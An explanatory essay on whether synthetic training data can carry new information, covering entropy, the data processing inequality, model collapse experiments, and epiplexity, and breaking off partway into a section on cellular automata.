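# Information in synthetic data and the choice of training objective

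## What synthetic data and information mean here

Synthetic data is training data produced by a model, a simulator or some other program, rather than written by people or recorded by instruments. Developers of language models now rely on it heavily. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that write new questions, modify old ones, answer them, compare the answers and filter out the bad ones. The datasets have also grown, from roughly 10 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in Alpaca, a 2023 set of generated instructions and answers, to roughly 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of generated reasoning. Generated text is cheap to produce, while the supply of human-written text is limited. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection in which the median year for using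 up the public stock of human-written text is 2028.

Whether a learner can get anything new from such data is a hard question. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, started with random moves and the rules of chess, learned only from games against itself, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). But when a language model is trained repeatedly on its own text, the text tends to lose variety and pick up errors, a decline known as model collapse. A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule out learning anything new in either case, because processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where the information in AlphaZero's network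 came from, given that the network is large but the rules and the learning algorithm are both short to describe. They find the question "surprisingly tricky". Much of the difficulty is that the words "information" and "new" can each mean several different things.

### Generators, learners and four kinds of data

The generator is the model or program that produces the data, and the learner is the model that trains on the data. One model can be both, and in the loop that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the learner from one round often becomes the generator for the next. The training objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases, such as the probability of the next word or a reward for winning.

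Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, count text, preferences between answers, rewards, and trajectories (step-by-step records of a model's attempt at a task) as synthetic data when a generator supplies them. Under their definition, training data are partly synthetic if a model wrote the working for a maths problem, even if a person wrote both the problem and its answer. They use "synthetic" to describe how data were produced, whether or not the data are true.

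It helps to sort synthetic data by where their content comes from:

- **A model's own samples.** Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, had language models produce text from nothing but the marker that opens a document, with no question or topic, and then trained models on the result.
- **Another model's output.** Alpaca's developers started from a small set of sample instructions and had an existing language model imitate the format to produce many more, as Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) recount in *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data*.
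- **Rewritten documents.** MetaMath, another project in that survey, took the questions in two existing maths collections and rewrote them, for example by rephrasing them or by turning them round so that the solver reasons backwards.
- **Simulations.** A game engine can draw street scenes for training a vision system. Because the program placed every car itself, it can also supply the correct label for each one.

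Real pipelines mix these freely, but the distinction matters because a rewritten document can contain facts from the original, while a simulated street contains only what its programmers put into it and whatever follows from that.

### Measuring information in bits

Information theory measures information by uncertainty. The starting point is surprisal: an outcome with probability $p(x)$ has a surprisal of $\log_2 (1/p(x))$ bits. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit. On a loaded coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries only 0.15 bits and tails 3.3. Entropy is the average surprisal of a variable, which Xu, in *Technical notes on information theory*, writes as

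$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, and the loaded coin has 0.47 bits. Entropy also limits compression, since no code can record the flips in fewer bits on average without losing some outcomes.

Mutual information connects two variables. It is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

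Here $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. If the two variables are independent, their mutual information is zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so the order of the variables does not matter.

The last quantity compares two probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of $P$ from $Q$ is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

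and it gives the extra surprise, on average, for someone who expects $Q$ when the truth is $P$. Someone who takes a fair coin for the loaded one suffers 0.74 bits of extra surprise per flip. The opposite mistake costs 0.53. The order matters, then, which is why "divergence" is a better word for it than "distance". Mutual information is itself a divergence: it measures how far the joint distribution of two variables lies from what it would be if they had nothing to do with each other.

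For example, suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair coins and loaded coins that land heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin without knowing its type, $X$, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and flips it once. The result, $Y$, is heads 70% of the time overall, so it has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Most of that entropy comes from the randomness of flipping, since even someone who knew the coin's type would have an average uncertainty of 0.73 bits about the result. The difference, about 0.15 bits, is the information the flip gives about the coin's type.

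Ten flips provide about 0.76 bits of information about which type of coin it is, roughly half of ten times 0.15, because later flips partly repeat the evidence of earlier ones. The calculation uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each type of coin after each possible number of heads, from zero to ten, then computes the remaining entropy and averages the results, weighted by how often each count occurs. On average, 0.24 bits of the original 1 remain, but the amount depends on the number of heads. Nine heads make the loaded coin about 40 times as likely as the fair one and leave only 0.17 bits of uncertainty. Seven heads, which is a little high for a fair coin and rather low for a loaded one, barely reduce the uncertainty, leaving 0.91 bits.

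### What training does with the data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Next-word training adjusts the model to make the actual next token less surprising. Over a text of $T$ tokens, it minimises the average surprisal

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, its weights. The expected value of this quantity is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts, as Lambert shows. If $q$ is the distribution that the text comes from and $p$ is the model's, then

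$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first part is the entropy of the text itself, which training cannot lower, so training can only reduce the second part. When the text is synthetic, $q$ is the generator's own distribution, and a model gets the best possible score by copying the generator exactly, including its mistakes. The formula does not measure whether the text is true.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same calculation on a narrower set of data. Developers collect prompts $x$ with chosen answers $y$ and train the model to raise $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, so only the surprise at the answer counts. The answers can come from people or from a stronger model. In a common variant, the model being trained writes several answers itself, and developers fine-tune it on those that pass a check.

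Reinforcement learning does without target answers. The model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. In the version that Li and colleagues set out, the direction of the update is

$$g \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make attempt $y$ more probable. The bracket in front, the reward $r$ minus a baseline $b$, sets how far they move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. Suppose a model solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and the average, 0.3, as the baseline. The bracket is then +0.7 for each correct attempt and −0.3 for each wrong one, so training makes the correct attempts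 more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all ten attempts fail, the bracket is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the problem, though it would still have learned something from a supplied answer.

### Three meanings of "new"

Suppose someone has written down ten flips of the coin, nine of them heads. Flipping it again produces a new fact about the world. Working out from the record that the coin is probably loaded produces a consequence that nobody had yet calculated, but no new fact. If the person then starts betting on heads, that is new behaviour. People who argue about whether synthetic data contain anything new often differ over which of these three they mean.

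Generated text can contain new facts. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on Gwern.net, describes, for example, a person who gives an old language model access to a private collection of documents and publishes the blog post it writes. A later model that trains on the post may learn facts that appear nowhere else in its training data. The post is synthetic, but it contains these facts because the old model had access to the documents.

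Chess is a clear example of consequences that a learner has not worked out. The same essay considers training a language model on games by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Everything in those games follows from the rules plus a great deal of searching, so a learner with the rules and unlimited computing time would gain nothing from them. Real learners have limited time, so the games give them results of computation that they could not repeat themselves. Mutual information does not measure this benefit, because if the rules and the search program together determine a move, no uncertainty about that move remains, however long the search takes.

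New behaviour can appear without outside feedback or new information. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) observe that models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. They sampled up to 50 answers per question from a model and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. On many tasks, this beat the usual method of picking the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning the model on the selected answers then preserved much of the benefit without repeated sampling. The procedure used no outside feedback, and Huang and colleagues accept that it cannot create information the model lacks. It makes the model more likely to give answers it could already give, which helps a user who asks only once.

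The data processing inequality limits only new facts. It does not limit working out consequences or changing behaviour, so it is consistent with AlphaZero but does not explain it.

### Information about what

Mutual information is always between two variables, so how much of it a dataset contains depends on the choice of the second variable. The ten coin flips have a total entropy of about 8.1 bits, of which only 0.76 concern the type of coin. The other 7.3 bits are needed to reproduce the exact sequence, but they don't help identify which coin came out of the bag. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines relevant information as the information that one signal provides about another. For example, if the task is to name the person in a picture of a face, the relevant information is whatever helps to predict the name.

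In machine learning, the training objective determines what that other signal is. For example, next-word training on records of amateur chess games uses the loser's blunders as targets just as it uses the winner's best moves, because the players made both. A model trained to predict the result from the position uses the same blunders as evidence that the player is about to lose. Rewarding a model for winning discourages it from making blunders.

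The effect of a false date in a paragraph from an old language model also depends on the training objective. Training a model to predict the next word makes it more likely to repeat the date, which does harm if people later ask it about history. But the error is among the most useful parts of the paragraph for a classifier learning to tell machine-written text from human writing.

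## Training a model on its own unselected output

If a language model writes a million documents and then trains on all of them, without anyone selecting or correcting them, it gains no information about anything outside itself. This follows from the data processing inequality.

### The data processing inequality

Let $X$ be the source, meaning whatever the learner is supposed to find out about, such as the type of a coin. $D$ is data that came from the source, and $Z$ is the model that training produces from the data. Training usually involves some chance, for example in the starting weights, but those random choices have nothing to do with $X$. Someone who already has $D$ would therefore learn nothing further about $X$ by looking at $Z$. The three variables form a chain, $X \to D \to Z$, and the inequality is

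$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

Li and colleagues prove it by counting the information that $D$ and $Z$ jointly hold about $X$ in two orders. Starting with the data gives $I(X;D) + I(X;Z\mid D)$, while starting with the model gives $I(X;Z) + I(X;D\mid Z)$, and the two totals must be equal.

The term $I(X;Z\mid D)$ is the information about the source that the model adds for someone who already has the data. It is zero, so $I(X;Z) = I(X;D) - I(X;D\mid Z)$. Since mutual information is never negative, the model holds at most as much information about the source as the data does. The difference, $I(X;D\mid Z)$, is the information about the source that someone with only the model could still gain from the data.

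In the example of the coin from the bag, ten flips held 0.76 bits of information about the type of coin. If someone fits a model by taking the share of heads as the probability of heads, simulates ten new flips with it, and throws the original record away, the simulated record holds only about 0.54 bits about the type of coin. Information is lost even though the simulation works as intended, because the simulated flips vary by chance. If the original record has nine heads, for example, the model gives heads a 90% probability, but ten simulated flips contain seven heads or fewer about 7% of the time. Simulating a million flips would reveal the fitted 90% almost exactly and keep nearly all of the 0.76 bits, though no number of simulated flips could bring the total above 0.76.

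In repeated self-training, the model $Z_t$ generates a dataset $D_t$, and training on that dataset produces the next model, $Z_{t+1}$. If nothing else enters, this is a closed loop, and the chain is $X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}$. Applying the inequality to it gives

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

in every round. The inequality rules out gains, but it does not say that there must be losses, because the two sides can be equal. Li and colleagues argue that in practice limited samples, limited model capacity and imperfect training make the loss strict, which is why they describe collapse as the predicted outcome of a closed loop. That prediction rests on those practical facts as well as on the theorem. To see how fast a model declines, and in what way, one has to look at what training on its own samples does to its weights.

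### Drift without a direction

Next-word training moves the weights in the direction that makes each training text more probable. If the texts are the model's own samples, these movements cancel out on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

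The first step uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm. The probabilities then cancel, leaving the gradient of their sum, which is zero because the sum is always 1.

A model of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time can have a single weight, the log-odds of heads. Training on a sampled head raises the weight by 0.1 times the step size, and training on a sampled tail lowers it by 0.9 times the step size. Heads come up nine times as often, so the changes cancel on average. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the same as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every attempt and no baseline.

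Any particular batch of samples will still differ slightly from the model's probabilities. Ten flips might include two tails, and the weight then moves down. In the next round the model samples from its new weights, so nothing pulls it back. With plain gradient steps, the weights therefore form a martingale, a random walk whose expected next position is always its current one. Larger batches and smaller steps slow the walk but don't steer it toward any particular value.

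Random drift in a model's weights can reduce the variety of its output, even if the drift favours no direction. Suppose a coin with a 90% chance of heads moves to 85% or 95% with equal probability. Its average chance of heads stays at 90%, but its average entropy falls from 0.469 bits to 0.448, because the curve of entropy against probability bends downwards. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove the general version for language models, provided that the entropy curve bends downwards along every possible update.

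They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on its own answers to grade-school maths questions. Its entropy rose in some steps and fell in others, but declined over the run. They then reversed the sign of the reward, giving every answer −1. Most steps raised the entropy, as one might expect when common answers are penalised most often, but the occasional falls were large. This is in line with the theorem's prediction that the expected entropy would still decline. These runs used a single random seed, so they illustrate the mechanism but give only a rough measure of its effect.

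The loss comes from sampling noise, without which self-training would leave the model unchanged. Huang, Yan and colleagues show this with a training method that compares the probabilities a student and a teacher assign to each sampled answer. If the two are the same model, the difference is zero for every sample and the weights don't change. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by defining any change in a model's predictions from training on its own samples as forgetting. The paper describes this explanation as tautological. The explanation does show why such changes are suspect, since nothing about the source could have justified them, but it doesn't measure their size.

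### When the cancellation fails

The pushes cancel only if the samples come from the model's exact distribution at its current weights and training uses all of them. Developers often break these conditions without thinking of it as adding anything. For example, many sample at a low temperature. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a coin model with a 90% chance of heads produces heads 98.8% of the time. Training on those flips pushes the model towards heads on average, and if the cycle repeats, the model ends up producing only heads.

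Keeping only some of the samples also gives training a direction, because the remaining samples follow a different distribution from the model's. Making many passes over one batch has the same effect. After the first step, the samples no longer come from the current model, and later steps fit the sampling noise in that batch.

A direction of this kind is occasionally right. At a temperature of 2, the model that gives heads a 90% probability produces heads 75% of the time. If the real coin also lands heads 75% of the time, training on these samples improves the model. But the samples contain no sign that the model was overconfident, so whoever chose the temperature either already knew this or picked a helpful value by chance.

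Two papers on image and other generative models disagree about how often self-training should help by luck. *Neon* (2025) proposes training a model briefly on its own output and then moving the weights in the opposite direction. It also proves that when the sampler favours less likely outputs and the model is already good, ordinary self-training helps and the reversal does not. *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* (2026) shows that self-training can also help when the sampler favours likely outputs. In its counterexample, the model's outputs are slightly too spread out, so training on sharper samples moves the model towards the target and the reversal moves it further away. The outcome depends on how the sampler's bias happens to align with the model's error, and a closed loop provides no way to determine this.

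### Two examples of collapse

Suppose 1% of items belong to a rare category, and a model that matches this share exactly generates 100 items. The expected number of rare items is one, but the chance of getting none is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If there are none, and the next model is trained on this sample by maximum likelihood, which sets each category's probability to its share of the sample, the rare category gets probability zero. It never comes back, because the new model will not generate any examples of it for later models to train on.

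The category's probability can also rise. Two rare items in the sample would double it. The probability is a martingale, so its average over all possible outcomes stays at 1%, but it can settle only at zero or one. The chance that the category has disappeared is 53% after two rounds and more than 80% after ten. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the loop ends with a single category if it runs for long enough. The chance that any particular category is the sole survivor equals its original probability, so the rare one has a 1% chance of taking over.

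Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that when each model in a chain is trained on the previous model's output, the time before a word disappears from the output is roughly proportional to the number of times it appeared in the original text.

The second example is a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, which has a mean and a variance. Maximum likelihood fits the variance as the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean sits in the middle of the samples by construction, so the samples lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean, and the fitted variance comes out too small on average:

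$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

With 100 samples per round, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average. After 100 rounds, the average remaining variance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few chains with unusually high variance raise the average.

The 1% bias is consistent with the zero average gradient, because the cancellation only covers the first small step, while refitting from scratch is a large jump to the best fit for the sample. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias and keeps the average variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with this unbiased fit the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit as the fitted mean drifts. After 100 rounds of 100 samples, the median chain has about 36%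 of its variance left.

### The first collapse experiments

The experiment that made model collapse widely known used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it continue each 64-token block of the articles with another 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they fine-tuned the next model on it. They repeated the cycle over several generations and ran each experiment five times.

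Performance on real text was measured by perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so lower is better. The original model scored 115 before fine-tuning on the real articles and 34 after. When later generations trained only on generated text, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher, or roughly 0.7 to 0.9 bits per token. This is a serious loss, but they still performed much better than the model that had never been fine-tuned. When each generation's training set kept 10% of the original data, the loss was minor.

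Later models wrote more text to which the original model assigned high probability, which indicates a loss of variety. They also wrote some text that the original would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about revival architecture with some wrong dates. The fifth-generation model wrote instead about something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages.

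The models in this experiment generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and discards the rest, rather than by sampling from their own distributions. Like a low temperature, beam search favours likely text, so the results combine random drift with a systematic bias, although they are sometimes taken to measure pure self-training. The set-up also differed from commercial practice. Transformer's 2024 news article *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* pointed out that the experimenters discarded most or all of the human text and did not check the generated text, whereas AI companies keep their human data, use synthetic data to fill gaps in it, and filter what they generate.

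### Replacing data and accumulating data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested how much model collapse depends on discarding the old data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Every round started with a fresh model, and each trained model generated a new dataset of the same size. In one version, this dataset replaced the previous one. In the other, it was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

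When each round's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, error on the original kind of story rose every round for every model size. By the eighth round, a 125-million-parameter model was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the synthetic data was added to the earlier data instead, the error stayed level or fell. Because this also gave the models more data to train on, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control with a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 sped up the decline, as one would expect, since a low temperature favours likely text.

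TinyStories is itself synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. This does not invalidate the experiment, because the stories were the source that the small models had to learn about, and the loop works the same way whether or not a person wrote them.

Accumulation worked less well on pictures. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image models called variational autoencoders on 200,000 photographs of faces. With replacement, the models eventually generated essentially one face. With accumulation, the error still rose, but much more slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. In a third test, with models that generate the shapes of molecules, most of the damage from replacement came in the first synthetic round, while accumulation kept the error roughly constant.

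The error can be calculated exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round of generated data adds new noise. If each batch replaces the previous one, the noise from every round counts in full and the errors add up. If the earlier data are kept, round $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise contributes only $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error.

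| Data in each round | Error after $n$ rounds, relative to the first model | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | $n$ | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, one batch larger each round | $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$ | 5.2 |
| Original data and all synthetic batches | $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$ | 1.63 |

The last sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.65. The middle sum grows without bound, though very slowly. Making the synthetic batches grow slightly faster would keep it bounded. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) arrives at such a schedule for unbiased fitting, in which the sample size in round $t$ grows as $t^{1+s}$ for some small positive $s$.

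The data processing inequality also helps explain why keeping the original data is useful. Every later model then has access to $D$ itself, so the upper limit on its information about the source stays at $I(X;D)$ instead of falling to whatever the previous model retained. But keeping the original data only bounds the damage. In the regression example, the error after the first round is always higher than it was at the start, so the best model in the chain is the one trained only on the original data.

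### How much real data is enough

Later work has made the conditions more precise, mostly for Gaussians. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculated how the variance changes when the original data stay in the pool and each round adds $n$ generated samples. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates their result: the average variance settles at a fraction $\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)/(\pi/\sqrt n)$ of the original, which is 98.4% for 100 samples per round. If each round's samples replace the earlier data instead, the variance goes to zero.

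The web also keeps gaining new human writing, mixed in with generated text that nobody has labelled. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study this situation. In each round of their set-up, a fraction $f_t$ of the new samples comes from the real distribution and the rest from the current model. All of them go into one pool, and the fit treats them alike. If $w_t$ is the new batch's share of the enlarged pool, the fitted Gaussian converges to the true one exactly when

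$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} f_t\, w_t = \infty$$

Each term is the share of fresh real data that a round adds to the pool. With batches of equal size, $w_t$ is roughly proportional to $1/t$, so any constant fraction of real data is enough, even 1%. The fraction can also fall slowly towards zero. If it falls like $1/\ln t$, the model still converges, but if it falls like $1/\sqrt t$, the model settles at the wrong answer. If no real data arrive after the start, the expected squared error of the mean stays between its starting value and twice that value.

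Long-run convergence can still be too slow to be useful. Turgeman and Tirer show that when less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error in the mean shrinks at the same rate as with purely real data. Above half, the rate drops quickly. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and $10^{15}$ times as much when 99% is. In simulations that started from 20 real samples and added 10 per round, the error rose by 25% at a synthetic share of 90% and by 62% at 99% before it began to fall. Recognising and removing generated samples would help a great deal when the synthetic share is this high.

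Gaussians are much simpler than language, so it isn't obvious how far these thresholds apply to language models. Turgeman and Tirer ran a small check with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on a standard set of small photographs. When every batch included some real images, quality was better than at the start in every later round. The improvement stopped after a while if most of the new images were synthetic, which the theory does not predict. Without any real images, quality never improved, but it did not deteriorate without limit. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds stable output over repeated rounds in a test on artificial ten-dimensional data, but 90% of each round's data was fresh, which leaves little of the loop to study.

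Qiao and colleagues prove that even when data accumulate and the original data stay in the pool, the variance falls to zero if each round keeps only the generated samples closest to some preferred target. This happens because selection pulls every new batch toward the same target, and the new batches eventually outnumber the original data.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, find another limit when the inputs are real and only the labels are generated. Analysts with thousands of candidate variables often rank them by how well each predicts the label, discard most of them, and fit a model to the rest. Zhang and Chen tested this procedure on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements, using labels passed through successive generations of models. The selected variables moved away from those that would have been selected using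 real labels, and models fitted to them performed worse, even when the final fit used real labels. Accumulating data helps as long as the relevant variables still rank above the others in the pooled data. Once the generated labels have reversed that ranking, a larger sample only makes the estimate of the wrong order more precise.

### A judge trained on its own verdicts

A closed loop can also form when a model evaluates text instead of writing it. Li and colleagues trained a judge model to decide whether answers met a user's requirements, such as being concise or following a certain format. In one setup, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation. They trained each new version of the judge on the previous version's verdicts.

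The judge accepted fewer answers in every round and ended up rejecting nearly everything, although the answers it was evaluating stayed the same. Its criticisms looked plausible individually, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect a problem without comparing acceptance rates across rounds. Li and colleagues report no figures for the decline.

Li and colleagues present the case as exactly what the data processing inequality predicts for a closed loop. It is consistent with the inequality, since the judge's verdicts carried less and less information about which answers met the requirements. But a drift towards accepting everything would have been equally consistent. The steady fall also looks unlike the random walk that exact sampling produces. The way the judge sampled its verdicts, or the way training used them, probably introduced a systematic bias, perhaps because a model that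 has to look for unstated requirements tends to find violations. Li and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

### What the inequality leaves open

The data processing inequality limits how much information a model can have about a chosen source only if no new information about that source enters the training loop. Many loops that look closed do let in new information. A program that checks the model's answers can add information about the task, and so can a person who sets the sampling temperature because they know the model is overconfident. AlphaZero generated all its own games, but it also got information from the rules of chess, which determined the result of each game.

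The data processing inequality also does not measure how well a learner uses the information it has. This is why a language model that already knows the rules of chess can still learn from Stockfish's games. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025), Turgeman and Tirer study another case, in which processing the inputs first can help a classifier even though this cannot add information about the labels. A model can improve in a similar way by taking a majority vote over its own answers and training on the winning answers.

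## How computation makes information usable

The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, yet AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of adjustable numbers. Finzi and colleagues argue that the network's contents came from the computation done during training. To make this precise, they needed a measure of information that computation can increase. Computation cannot increase information under the standard measures, because they ignore how long a calculation takes.

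### Why the standard measures miss AlphaZero

Entropy measures uncertainty, and AlphaZero's training involves very little of it. The program uses random numbers, but computers normally produce these by running a fixed calculation on a short seed. Someone with the program and the seed could repeat the training and get the same network, so the network's entropy is no larger than the seed's. Another standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. This is also small for the network, because the rules, the training program and the seed are all short and together make a program that outputs it.

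An observer with unlimited computation would not need AlphaZero. A short program could play out every possible continuation of the game and pick the best move, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so in practice it would never finish. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (kothasuhas, 2025) gives a similar example from mathematics, in which a short program goes through every possible string of symbols and keeps those that Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, accepts as theorems. By the standard measures, the collection of all such theorems therefore has almost no structure.

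Philosophers have long asked how a deduction can be informative if its conclusion follows from its premises. Jaakko Hintikka, who called this the "scandal of deduction", answered around 1970 that deduction can increase a sentence's surface information but not its depth information. Finzi and colleagues make a similar distinction but base it on the time available for a calculation.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

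Their starting point is an older principle, that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest full description. The description has two parts: a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and a record of the actual dataset, which takes fewer bits if the program gave it a higher probability. Finzi and colleagues add a time limit $T$ and consider only programs that finish within it. The best of these is

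$$P^* = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\big\}$$

where $X$ is the whole dataset, $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the last term is the average surprisal of the data. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and time-bounded entropy is the surprise that remains:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$$

For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a program that treats it as fair uses 1 bit per flip, while one that stores the right probability uses 0.47 on average. If storing the probability makes the program 10 bits longer, it isn't worth doing for ten flips, where it saves only about 5 bits, but it is for a thousand flips, where it saves 531. Larger datasets justify longer programs, so epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data.

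Fair coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program only has to give every sequence the same probability. A string that keeps repeating 01 has almost none of either.

The time limit matters most for pseudorandom generators. These programs stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin flips, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If a generator $G$ turns a seed $U_k$ of $k$ bits into $n$ bits, the Shannon entropy of the result is at most $k$. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to fast programs,

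$$H_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) > n - 2 - n\varepsilon, \qquad S_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le c + n\varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the tiny advantage that the best fast test has over guessing. So a generator that stretches 256 bits into a million would produce nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. This is because a fast program that gave these strings noticeably higher probability than other strings would also work as a test for them, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, as most of cryptography does.

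A fixed calculation can create a great deal of unpredictability, but this is of no use to a learner. Proving that data can have high epiplexity is harder. Under a similar cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues show that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. That guarantees only a constant number of extra bits each time the length doubles, far less than they estimate for natural data. The evidence that computation can create large amounts of learnable structure therefore comes from experiments.

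### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. They measure a network's information content by counting the information in its training run, because counting the bits needed to store its weights would greatly overstate that content, especially for a large network trained on little data.

Training starts with a network $P_0$ that knows nothing. Before each step, an encoder records the next token in a code based on the network's current predictions, which takes $\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i)$ bits for token $Z_i$, and the network then trains on that token. Someone with the record and the same starting network could decode the first token, make the same update, decode the next token, and so on, ending up with both the data and the trained network $P_M$. Subtracting what the data would cost to record with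 the finished network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

$$|P_M| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\big(\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i) - \log_2 1/P_M(Z_i)\big)$$

The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level on a plot of loss against training tokens. If the loss falls steadily from 6 bits per token to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays level, the estimate is a million bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss stays flat, and also for trivial data, because the loss drops suddenly. It is large when the loss falls far and slowly.

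The estimate is partly heuristic. Both terms in the subtraction are upper bounds on the shortest possible descriptions, and the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low. A program of the estimated length is also not guaranteed to run within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues therefore use a second method, in which a student network trains on samples from a teacher network. At each step they count only the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions, which gives an explicit program with a known running time. This method is typically 2 to 10 times slower. The area under the curve is usually several times larger than the more rigorous figure, but the two methods rank datasets in much the same order. The area is therefore useful for comparing datasets but unreliable as a measure of the absolute number of bits.

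### Cellular automata and chess games

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives the new value for each of the eight possible neighbourhoods, so there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its starting state. For each of three rules, they estimated epiplexity and time-bounded entropy on 100 million tokens of final rows.

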